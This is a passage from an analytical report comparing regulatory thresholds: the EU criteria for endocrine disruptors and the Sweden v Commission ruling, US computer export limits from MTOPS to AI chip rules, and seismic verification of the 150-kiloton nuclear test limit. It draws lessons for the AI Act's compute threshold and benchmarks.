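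These criteria were ready to use, but they were a proxy for endocrine disruption. A chemical that caused liver tumours in mice and lowered the birth weight of rats could automatically count as an endocrine disruptor, even if it did both without affecting hormones. Another that suppressed thyroid hormones in adults but showed no sign of harming reproduction would meet neither test. The classifications also concern human health, so they would miss a chemical that made male fish produce eggs but had no effect on rats. The pesticides regulation separately restricted substances that disrupt the hormones of wildlife, but had no interim criteria for identifying them.

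The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, reviewed the assessments of 41 pesticide substances that it had published since 2014. They raised concerns about hormone disruption for 15 of the substances. By the campaign group PAN Europe's count, six of the 15 did not meet the interim criteria and two had inconclusive results, so the criteria missed nearly half of the 13 with a clear result. EFSA warned that the numbers were too small for statistical analysis, and they do not show how many substances the criteria wrongly identified as disruptors.

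### Potency and safe doses

The Commission could draw on an existing definition of endocrine disruptors, which the World Health Organization had proposed in 2002 and EFSA endorsed in February 2013. By that October the Commission had made draft criteria public. Much of the dispute was about whether the criteria should consider dose.

One question was whether the definition should include a potency cut-off, so that only chemicals that cause harm at low doses would count. Suppose chemical A reduces rats' fertility at 1 milligramme per kilogramme of body weight a day, and chemical B does so only at 500. With a cut-off of 10, only A would count as an endocrine disruptor. Supporters argued that without a cut-off the EU would ban chemicals that are harmless at any dose people encounter. Opponents answered that the legislature had chosen to regulate by hazard, which is a chemical's capacity to cause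 harm, rather than by risk, which also depends on the dose people receive. A cut-off could also miss a weak disruptor that causes harm early in pregnancy or in combination with other chemicals.

Scientists also disagreed about whether endocrine disruptors have a safe dose. Some argued that the body corrects small disturbances to its hormones, so doses below a certain threshold do no harm. Others argued that because hormones are already at work in the body, even a tiny extra amount adds to their effect. Experiments at high doses cannot easily settle this, because the disputed effects would occur at much lower ones.

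In the summer of 2013, critics attacked the Commission's draft as unscientific and bad for the internal market. The Commission did not adopt it. In 2014 it published a roadmap with four options, ranging from keeping the interim criteria to adding potency to the WHO definition, and began an impact assessment to compare them. Health Care Without Harm Europe's *European Commission 'Breached Law' on EDCs Criteria Definition Delay* blames lobbying by industry and pesticide groups for the assessment. The source is a campaign group, but the Commission later cited the criticism of its draft in court.

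### Sweden v Commission

Sweden raised the delay with the Commission in October 2013, two months before the deadline. The Commission answered in February 2014 that it planned an impact assessment and a public consultation, according to *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers. Sweden then formally asked the Commission to act. The Commission replied in May that the work was still going on, and Sweden sued in July.

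Sweden sued under Article 265 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets a member state ask the EU courts to declare that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. It based the case on the biocides regulation, which imposed the stronger duty. France, Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland joined the case on Sweden's side, as did Parliament and the Council, which had set the deadline.

An institution can stop such a case by "defining its position" when someone asks it to act. The EU's General Court held that the Commission's replies had not done this, since a letter explaining that work continues does not define a position.

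According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), which summarises the ruling of 16 December 2015, the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt the criteria by the date in the regulation. The Court rejected the Commission's argument that the date was only a target, because the wording was plain. The legislature had not changed the date, and the Commission had never proposed that it should.

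The Court also rejected the Commission's other arguments. It considered criticism of the Commission's draft irrelevant to whether the Commission had to act in time. The Commission could not rely on the effect on the internal market either, because the legislature had already weighed trade against health and the Commission had no power to reopen that decision. The regulation did not require an impact assessment, and the Court added that even such a requirement would not have excused missing the deadline.

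The Court also held that the criteria had to be based on scientific data about the endocrine system, "independently of all other considerations, in particular economic ones", in the translation quoted by the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the draft Commission regulation amending Annex II* (2017). This made much of the impact assessment irrelevant to the choice of criteria, because the Commission could study what each definition would cost farmers but could not choose a definition for that reason.

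Sweden's victory did not produce criteria quickly. The Court could declare that the Commission had broken the law, but it could not write the criteria itself. The treaty requires an institution that loses such a case to comply, but sets no deadline. The Commission finished its impact assessment first, publishing the *Impact Assessment Report on Criteria to identify EDs* (2016) together with the proposed criteria in June 2016. By February 2017 it had put forward four versions and adopted none, according to *Disrupted Criteria* (2017) by the environmental lawyers' group ClientEarth.

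### An exemption for insect hormones

Some pesticides are designed to disrupt hormones. An insecticide may, for example, stop caterpillars from moulting. The Commission's final draft for pesticides would have required assessors to ignore any effects of such a substance on organisms in the same phylum as the pest. Caterpillars, bees and shrimps are all arthropods, so assessors would have had to ignore any disruption of hormones in bees or shrimps.

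The Commission had a scientific argument for this exemption. Hormones differ between phyla, so a substance aimed at insect hormones is unlikely to harm people or other vertebrates in the same way. The substance would still have to pass an ordinary risk assessment, including for bees. But that argument does not explain why an effect on bees' hormones should not count as endocrine disruption.

On 4 October 2017 Parliament blocked the draft by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions. It argued that the exemption was a change to the ban itself rather than a scientific matter, and that the Commission had no power to make this change because the ban is an essential element of the pesticides regulation. In the record of a committee meeting that February, officials had supported this argument by explaining that the provision "allows that the cut-off criteria will not be applied" to these substances.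 The Commission regretted the vote and reportedly said that it had needed the exemption to win over enough member states (Scholz (2017), of Parliament's research service).

The European Commission removed the exemption from the pesticide criteria, which it adopted as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018). But the same exemption is still in the biocide criteria, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100* (2017), which Parliament did not block. An insecticide for crops and one for kitchens can therefore have the same effect on bees' hormones but be classified differently. The exemption matters less for biocides, because the ban on endocrine-disrupting biocides is mainly about harm to people.

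| | Biocides | Pesticides |
|---|---|---|
| Law containing the ban | May 2012 | October 2009 |
| Deadline | 13 December 2013, to adopt criteria | 14 December 2013, to present a draft |
| Commission adopts criteria | 4 September 2017 | 19 April 2018 |
| Criteria apply | 7 June 2018 | 10 November 2018 |
| Time from deadline to application | Almost 4½ years | Almost 5 years |

The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018) corrected the last of these dates, in the pesticide criteria, from 20 October 2018 to 10 November.

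### Three things to prove

The final criteria follow the WHO definitions that were available before the deadline. A substance is an endocrine disruptor if it alters how the endocrine system works and that alteration causes an adverse effect in an organism or its offspring. Assessors weigh all relevant studies, including those with negative results, and the link between the alteration and the adverse effect has to be biologically plausible. The criteria set no potency cut-off, although PAN Europe complains in *Identification of endocrine disrupting pesticides* that assessors still took potency into account.

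EFSA and the EU chemicals agency, ECHA, explained how to apply the legal criteria in their *Guidance for the identification of endocrine disruptors in biocides and pesticides* (2018). It focuses on oestrogens, androgens, thyroid hormones and the body's production of steroid hormones, because these have the best-established tests. In one test, a laboratory gives a chemical to young female rats and weighs the uterus. If it is heavier than normal, the chemical probably acts like oestrogen. That alone does not prove harm, so assessors also need evidence of harm, such as a study in which exposed rats have fewer young. They must then judge whether the oestrogen-like activity plausibly explains the smaller litters.

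The agencies issued the guidance on 7 June 2018, the day the biocide criteria took effect, according to the European Commission's *Revised draft criteria published*. Companies had seen a draft during a consultation the previous winter, but a long animal study can take years. Much of the existing evidence came from studies not designed to answer the new questions, and the Commission expected it might have to ask applicants for more data.

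Critics thought the criteria demanded too much proof, according to The Scientist's *E.U. to Identify Endocrine Disrupters in Pesticides*. In its 2017 resolution, Parliament noted that agreed test protocols existed for only some hormonal effects. It also objected that the draft guidance required "robust experimental observations" of how a chemical causes harm, while the criteria required only that the chemical alter the endocrine system. Parliament feared that the guidance would largely determine how strict the law was, as CEN's test method had done for nickel.

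Parliament also wanted a category for suspected endocrine disruptors, but the final criteria do not include one. This reversed the interim criteria, which were based entirely on suspected hazards. Before 2018, a substance suspected of both causing cancer and harming reproduction automatically counted as an endocrine disruptor. Under the final criteria, it counts only if the evidence links its effects to hormones.

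### At least six pesticides

More than a decade after the pesticides regulation took effect, the health campaign group HEAL knew of only one pesticide substance, the fungicide mancozeb, that the authorities had publicly identified as an endocrine disruptor for humans. PAN Europe's *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)* names five others: triflusulfuron-methyl, asulam-sodium, benthiavalicarb, metiram and clofentezine. The total is at least six and probably higher, since neither source gives an official count.

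The number is small compared with EFSA's earlier finding of concerns about 15 of 41 sampled substances. A concern is weaker than a formal identification, so some of the 15 may not meet the criteria. But the delay also gave substances more time on the market. In 2015 PAN Europe reported that the Commission was considering a second extension of the approvals for ten of those 15. The Commission had until June 2025 for biocides and November 2025 for pesticides to report to national experts on how the criteria were working. It published its *Assessment of the experience gained from the application of the scientific criteria* (2025) on 28 November.

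The category has since spread beyond pesticides and biocides to the EU's general rules on labelling chemicals, which now have hazard classes for endocrine disruptors. According to *Regulatory provisions*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), companies have had to use these classes for new substances since 1 May 2025 and must use them for substances already on the market by 1 November 2026. One of the classes covers suspected disruptors, which Parliament had wanted in 2017.

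### "No later than" and "when necessary"

Article 51(3) of the AI Act also obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts, but only "when necessary", and it sets no deadline. This would make it much harder to sue over the missing benchmarks for high-impact capabilities.

Suppose France asked the Commission in January 2027 to adopt benchmarks, and the Commission replied that it was still reviewing the matter. A similar reply failed against Sweden because the Commission had missed a fixed deadline. France would instead have to prove that benchmarks had already become necessary. It could argue that Article 51(1)(a) refers to technical tools that nobody has chosen, and that the compute threshold no longer tracks the most advanced models. The Commission could answer that existing tests saturate too quickly to put into law. EU courts usually give the Commission wide discretion over complex technical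 questions, so France would probably lose.

France might not get benchmarks even if it won. If the Court found only that the compute threshold was out of date, the Commission could comply by raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, since the AI Act's compute presumption can stay in place indefinitely. The biocides regulation left no such alternative, because it required the Commission to specify criteria and treated the interim ones as temporary.

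A company would find it even harder to bring this kind of case. A member state can sue without showing that the inaction affects it, but a company can normally complain only that an institution failed to adopt a measure addressed to that company or directly affecting it in particular. Benchmarks would apply to every provider, so a developer that wanted to know whether its model was in the category would have to persuade a government, Parliament or the Council to sue.

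A deadline in the AI Act would have made the duty enforceable, but it might not have produced results quickly. Sweden got its judgment two years after the deadline for the biocide criteria, and the criteria applied two and a half years after that. If the Act had required benchmarks by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began, the same delay would have put them into use in early 2030. A strict deadline could also have pushed the Commission to choose benchmarks that the best models would saturate within months. The legislature could have reduced that risk by also requiring regular updates, each with its own deadline.

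## Export controls on fast computers

Unlike the EU legislators who restricted endocrine disruptors without a way to identify them, American officials controlling computer exports in the 1990s had a formula that scored every machine and a limit on that score. But computers improved so quickly that the limit kept going out of date, and the formula gradually stopped measuring what mattered.

### Theoretical operations per second

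Buyers can use powerful computers to forecast the weather, but also to design weapons or simulate nuclear explosions, so the United States restricts their export. In 1991 the Commerce Department began deciding which computers needed an export licence by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Manufacturers worked out the score from a computer's design, without running any software on it. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less. An operation on numbers of B binary digits, or bits, had a weight of 1/3 + B/96, so a 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 16-bit operation as 0.5. A chip that could do 500 million 64-bit operations a second scored 500 MTOPS. If it could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation, its score doubled to 1,000. The faster 16-bit operations helped with video and sound but not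 with scientific simulations, which mostly need 64-bit arithmetic.

The score also left out much of what makes a computer fast in practice. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that MTOPS depended heavily on the processor's clock speed. MTOPS did not measure how long the processor waited for data from memory or how quickly data moved within the machine, so two computers with the same score could perform very differently.

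Officials, companies and academics had discussed this in December 1997. They found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS score by a factor of two, but considered the measure still good enough for a single processor. They also recommended reviewing any measure every two years.

### From 12.5 to 190,000

By 1993 the limit was very low. Computers above 12.5 MTOPS needed a licence, and HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) compared that level to a home computer costing about $1,000. President Clinton raised the limit to 194 MTOPS, and raised the threshold for supercomputers, which faced stricter controls, from 195 to 2,000. Industry lobbyists had asked for these exact figures. Japan, which had an agreement with the United States on supercomputer exports, would go no higher than 1,500.

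From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Buyers in "Tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, could get moderately powerful computers without a licence, and the limit was higher for civilian buyers than for military ones. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and the Commerce Department web page *High Performance Computer Export Controls* record most of the later changes. For 1996 onwards, the table gives the Tier 3 limits.

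| In force from | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Advance notice needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | 12.5 (supercomputers defined as 195 or more) | No such duty |
| Late 1993 | 194 (supercomputers 2,000, then 1,500 from 1994) | No such duty |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | No such duty |
| November 1997 | Unchanged | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 2,000 military | 2,000 |
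| Early 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 6,500 military | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | 12,500 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 12,500 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12,500, then 28,000 in February and 85,000 in March |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The notice line rose 95-fold in a little over four years, which means that it doubled about every eight months.

### A number in an Act of Congress

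The last column of the table exists because Congress did not trust the 1996 rules, which left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licensing rules, and a Chinese military research institute acquired one made by Sun Microsystems.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for 1998, passed in November 1997. As enacted, section 1211 required anyone who wanted to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department. The department had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a licence. Otherwise, the sale could go ahead.

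The President could raise the 2,000 figure, but each new level took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress justifying it. Because the line was doubling every eight months, a new level could be most of a doubling out of date by the time it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. Computer exporters had supported a shorter wait, while security officials were concerned about it, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

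The act's inspection rule was even less flexible. It required officials to check on every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after its delivery to a Tier 3 country, and at first the President could not change that figure. Congress had to amend the act in 1999 to make the inspection threshold follow the notice line. In January 2002 there was still a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

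Removing the number from the statute was harder than raising it. In January 2001, Clinton recommended that the next administration seek repeal of these provisions, but the House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. When the government raised the limit again in 2016, the President still had to send Congress a report under the 1998 act (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016).

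There was a good argument for involving Congress. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 1999 said the provision only gave the government a chance to review supercomputer exports and had not shut them down. The provision also forced the President to justify each increase in public, which mattered when the industry was lobbying hard for higher limits. Congress could still have required the reports without the six-month wait, or without writing 2,000 into the law.

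### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, an expensive but otherwise ordinary desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. The 450 MHz version scored 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*. That put it above the notice line. Clinton had announced in July that the line would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the 180-day wait kept the old figure in force until January.

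MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries during those months. Apple used this in an advertisement claiming that the government had classified the computer as a weapon. The claim was false because the controls also covered civilian goods with possible military uses.

The act did not ban these sales either. The licence threshold for civilian buyers was already 12,300, so a school in Israel could have bought a G4 without a licence after a 10-day review if no agency objected. That delay might be tolerable for a supercomputer costing millions, but not for a product that Apple wanted to sell in shops.

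Other desktop computers were close behind. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* put computers with Intel's Pentium III processor at about 1,300 MTOPS in mid-1999, so a machine with two of these processors could also exceed the threshold. By 2004, most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000. Raising the threshold solved the G4's problem completely, at least for a while.

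### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

Raising the licence threshold could not solve the problem of clusters. The law applied to each exported computer separately, but a buyer could import dozens of uncontrolled computers and connect them into one much more powerful system. When the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that people had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts.

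Building a cluster added only 10% to 30% to the cost of the computers. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the necessary programming. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

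Clusters could not fully replace supercomputers, because they were harder to run than to build and worked badly on problems that could not be split into parts. If some military problems could not be split, controls on single powerful machines could still have been useful. But a buyer could also get around the limit with one machine, because officials scored a computer in the configuration the seller shipped. A machine with four processor slots might leave the United States with one processor, and the owner could later fill the other slots with uncontrolled chips.

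One idea GAO collected was to raise the limit to 70,000 to match the best clusters. The law would then have treated a cluster and a single machine of similar power the same way, but it would not have kept either out of a foreign weapons laboratory.

### How Presidents justified each increase

The 1998 act required the President's report to cover whether other countries could already supply computers up to the new level, every potential military use of those computers, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found the two reports from 2000 inadequate.

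The August report set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS mainly because the industry expected computers with a score of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. It discussed clusters but did not mention that they could reach 70,000 MTOPS. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that had run on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit opened to civilian buyers. GAO found only 22 applications in the August report.

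The Defense Department had a point when it answered that almost any computer could run a wide range of military applications. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a well-known story that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a supercomputer with a score of 958. By the time of GAO's report, ordinary desktop computers were faster.

The limit had therefore become a forecast of which computers the government could no longer control. This was partly sensible, because a ban on widely sold computers protects nobody. But it made higher limits that mostly reflected the market look like decisions about danger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) made similar criticisms of later increases.

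### Choosing a new formula

By 2000, according to GAO, government experts and computer companies agreed that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid" as a test for export licences, but they had not agreed on a replacement.

An advisory committee to the Commerce Department considered counting processors, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. It also looked at Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer on a standard mathematical problem. A computer's Linpack result changes with its operating system, which the exporter might not know, and some industry representatives warned that designers could get around any specific benchmark. Other experts suggested controlling any machine fast enough for the list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. That limit would have risen automatically, much like the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models. In 1999, the Defense Department had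 rejected automatic increases.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argued in 2001 that no measure would work and that the government should drop these controls. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect measure was better than none.

GAO recommended a panel of experts, and later recorded that one of its recommendations had led to a government and industry group that developed a replacement formula. The Departments of Defense and Energy ran benchmark tests in 2004. In April 2005 the United States proposed a new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, and its members agreed in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, put the new formula into American rules on 24 April 2006 through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer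 Performance*.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the peak rate, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole series of numbers, were the basis of specialised supercomputers. The limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops".

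A vector machine with a peak of one teraflop scored 0.9 and needed a licence, while a cluster of ordinary processors with the same peak scored 0.3 and did not. The cluster could reach 2.5 teraflops before it needed a licence, compared with 0.83 for the vector machine.

The revised formula corrected two faults. The earlier one had let short operations inflate a computer's score by as much as a factor of two, and it had given specialised machines the same score as ordinary ones that were less useful for military work. The new weights were rough averages from tests on a range of applications, and the formula still left out the speed of memory and of connections between processors. The Bureau had rejected more detailed formulas because they were hard to define or needed more confidential data from manufacturers.

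The new formula didn't bring clusters under export control. The Bureau chose 0.75 partly because China had already built fast clusters from ordinary parts. It stopped trying to control machines that anyone could assemble and concentrated on those that only a few companies could make.

In 2006, the Bureau replaced MTOPS figures in about 20 places in its computer rules but kept the old MTOPS formula for some controls on microprocessors. It also found an exemption for computers up to 500 MTOPS that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" as they raised the main limit. By then, no computer that slow was subject to the relevant controls.

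### AI chips just below the limit

Adjusted peak performance was unsuitable for AI chips because it doesn't count operations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which developers mostly use to train AI models. In October 2022 the Bureau introduced a separate control on chips for China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800.

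The speed condition had a technical basis, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections can leave the chips idle. But a chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so a manufacturer could avoid the control by reducing the connection speed alone.

Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered them the H800, a version of the more powerful H100. The H800 scored about 989 × 16 = 15,800, more than three times the processing limit, but its connections also ran at 400.

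This was legal and a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. Nvidia changed the feature that triggered the licence requirement and kept most of what made the chips useful. The slower connections were a handicap, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on H800s.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the criteria with two simpler paragraphs. It dropped the connection speed criterion and kept the processing calculation, now called "total processing performance". Any chip scoring 4,800 or above now needed a licence regardless of its connection speed, so the A800 and H800 lost their exemption.

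The Bureau also added "performance density", which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split a controlled chip into smaller ones to avoid the controls. Half an A100 would score 2,496, below the 4,800 threshold. But it would also have half the area, about 413 square millimetres, so its density would still be 6.0. The rule covered chips with a density of 5.92 or more if their total processing performance was at least 1,600.

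Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under a lower limit of 2,400 that applied to many less dense chips. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps in running a finished model, but neither of the new measures covered memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, though it later allowed sales.

In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its policy towards China, agreeing to consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory, falls within these limits. The Bureau was by then measuring memory as well as processing power, but it set the limits high enough to permit chips far more powerful than the A800.

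### Changing a number and changing a metric

The Power Mac G4 and the clusters exposed different failures in the controls. The G4 exceeded the performance threshold because the threshold was out of date, and raising it solved the problem. Changing the threshold could not bring clusters under the controls, because officials rated individual machines and buyers could assemble their own systems from them.

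The number was much easier to correct. Between July 1999 and January 2002, Presidents announced five increases for Tier 3 countries. Each needed little more than a forecast of what manufacturers would soon sell, which the industry was eager to provide. The main obstacle was the waiting period Congress had written into the law. An agency with the power to change the number by regulation could have acted within weeks.

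Replacing the formula took far longer. In 1995, a Stanford study for the government concluded that changes in technology made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls, but the new formula came more than ten years later. Officials first had to decide which computers they most wanted to keep from other countries, then find a measure that identified them and persuade the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt it.

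The AI chip rules show that regulators can also change a metric quickly. The Bureau replaced its 2022 criteria on its own, by regulation, in about a year, after two products had made the loophole obvious. It could not change the metric in the 1998 act that way, nor can California's agencies change the compute threshold in SB 53.

Replacing the metric quickly did not guarantee a good one, since the H20 soon exposed another gap. But a slow replacement can arrive after most of the problem has gone. In 2006 the Bureau expected the new formula and limit to cut licence applications for powerful computers by about 90%, or only six applications, over six months.

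## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

American officials could calculate a computer's export score from its design, but they had no such access to Soviet nuclear weapons. To police the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, they had to estimate the size of each explosion from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. The method was sound, but the US government corrected too little for local rock and so overestimated the explosions. In the 1980s it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit that the Soviets were probably keeping.

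### A limit observed before it was in force

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it was to limit underground weapons tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified the treaty by then, but each announced that year that it would observe the limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990.

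The limit was probably set at 150 kilotons because, of the three figures proposed, it interfered least with American weapons development. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The Secretary of State then raised the figure because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Measurement had little to do with the choice, since seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

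Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. This "whoops" clause did not cover mistakes by the country measuring the yield.

### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by an agency that advised Congress, explains how analysts turn them into a yield. They measure the height of the largest early wave (A) and the duration of one cycle (T), then calculate the "body-wave magnitude":

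magnitude = log(A ÷ T) + a correction for distance

The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as high adds 1 to the magnitude. Analysts average the results from many stations and convert the average into kilotons with a curve fitted to past explosions of known yield. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, a later study, gives a curve for part of the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With Y as the yield in kilotons, it is:

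magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log Y

A 150-kiloton test there should therefore have a magnitude of 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18 = 6.20.

American analysts did not have this curve in 1976. They had data from their own tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves, while the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits it well. The same bomb therefore looks bigger if it explodes in Kazakhstan. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a review from the 1990s, puts the difference at around 0.35 magnitude units. If the two curves have the same slope, the one for Nevada is roughly:

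magnitude = 4.13 + 0.79 × log Y

An analyst who used the Nevada curve on the Soviet test would get log Y = (6.20 − 4.13) ÷ 0.79 = 2.62, or about 416 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to have nearly three times the permitted yield.

The United States had already made this mistake with one of its own bombs. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

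Averaging more stations reduces random errors but cannot remove this one, because it pushes every reading in the same direction. Only calibration can, which here means checking the curve against explosions of known yield at the same site. (Scores for AI models have a similar weakness when testers use different conditions.)

### Half a correction

In April 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. A year after the reports began, the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the Nevada curve needed correcting for Soviet tests. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet explosion.

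Applying only half of the 0.35 correction makes a 150-kiloton test look like one of about 250 kilotons. In effect, the panel denied the party being measured the benefit of the doubt that CEN gave when it revised the nickel test.

In a January 1984 message, President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union "is likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). His administration repeated this in later reports. *NSDD 161*, an internal directive, acknowledged "verification uncertainties" but upheld the finding.

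Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the yield of a Soviet test on 14 September 1980 at 320 to 640 kilotons. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated it at 150 kilotons, a figure the Office of Technology Assessment later published. According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, Sykes and Ines Cifuentes also concluded that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, while those who alleged cheating put them at 260 to 800. Evernden and Marsh (1987) likewise attributed the larger Soviet signals to differences in geology.

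The government's scientific panels kept recommending a larger correction, and officials increased it several times. The accusation of Soviet cheating persisted, partly because officials treated uncertainty as if it were evidence of cheating. Analysts usually described P-wave estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300.

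Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors are independent, the chance of two such tests both being measured at 150 or less is one in 1,600, so a country cannot plan to cheat by relying on random error. It could exploit a systematic error that made its tests look smaller, but the error in this case made Soviet tests look larger.

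### The data that waited for ratification

The negotiators had foreseen the need for calibration, so the original protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two tests for each distinct testing area. But unlike the EU's nickel limit, which had to wait for its test method, the treaty had to be ratified before this exchange was due. The US Senate twice failed to complete ratification. Some senators worried that nobody could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and their doubts held up the data that could have settled the question.

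The exchange itself was also open to a reasonable objection, because the protocol gave the Americans no independent way to check the yields the Soviets declared. If the Soviets had passed off a 250-kiloton explosion as 150 kilotons, the Americans would have adjusted their curve to match and underestimated the yield of every later test.

Politics prolonged the delay. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete test ban, and President Reagan opposed further restrictions. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete ban exaggerated the measurement problem to stall. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group involved in monitoring Soviet tests. But they quote a former Reagan defence official who wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw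 the limitations of their preferred measuring method as "virtues" because those limitations slowed progress towards a ban.

Private scientists went ahead without the governments. Under a 1986 agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Natural Resources Defense Council set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size nearby, one equivalent to just ten tons of TNT, to help calibrate seismic readings from the area. When members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in 1987, the White House refused, even though it complained that seismologists had no hard data from the Soviet Union.

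### Two explosions in 1988

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX. A crew drills a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. But for a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb would change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Analysing the radioactive debris was accurate to about 10%, but could reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

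In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. Both yields had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

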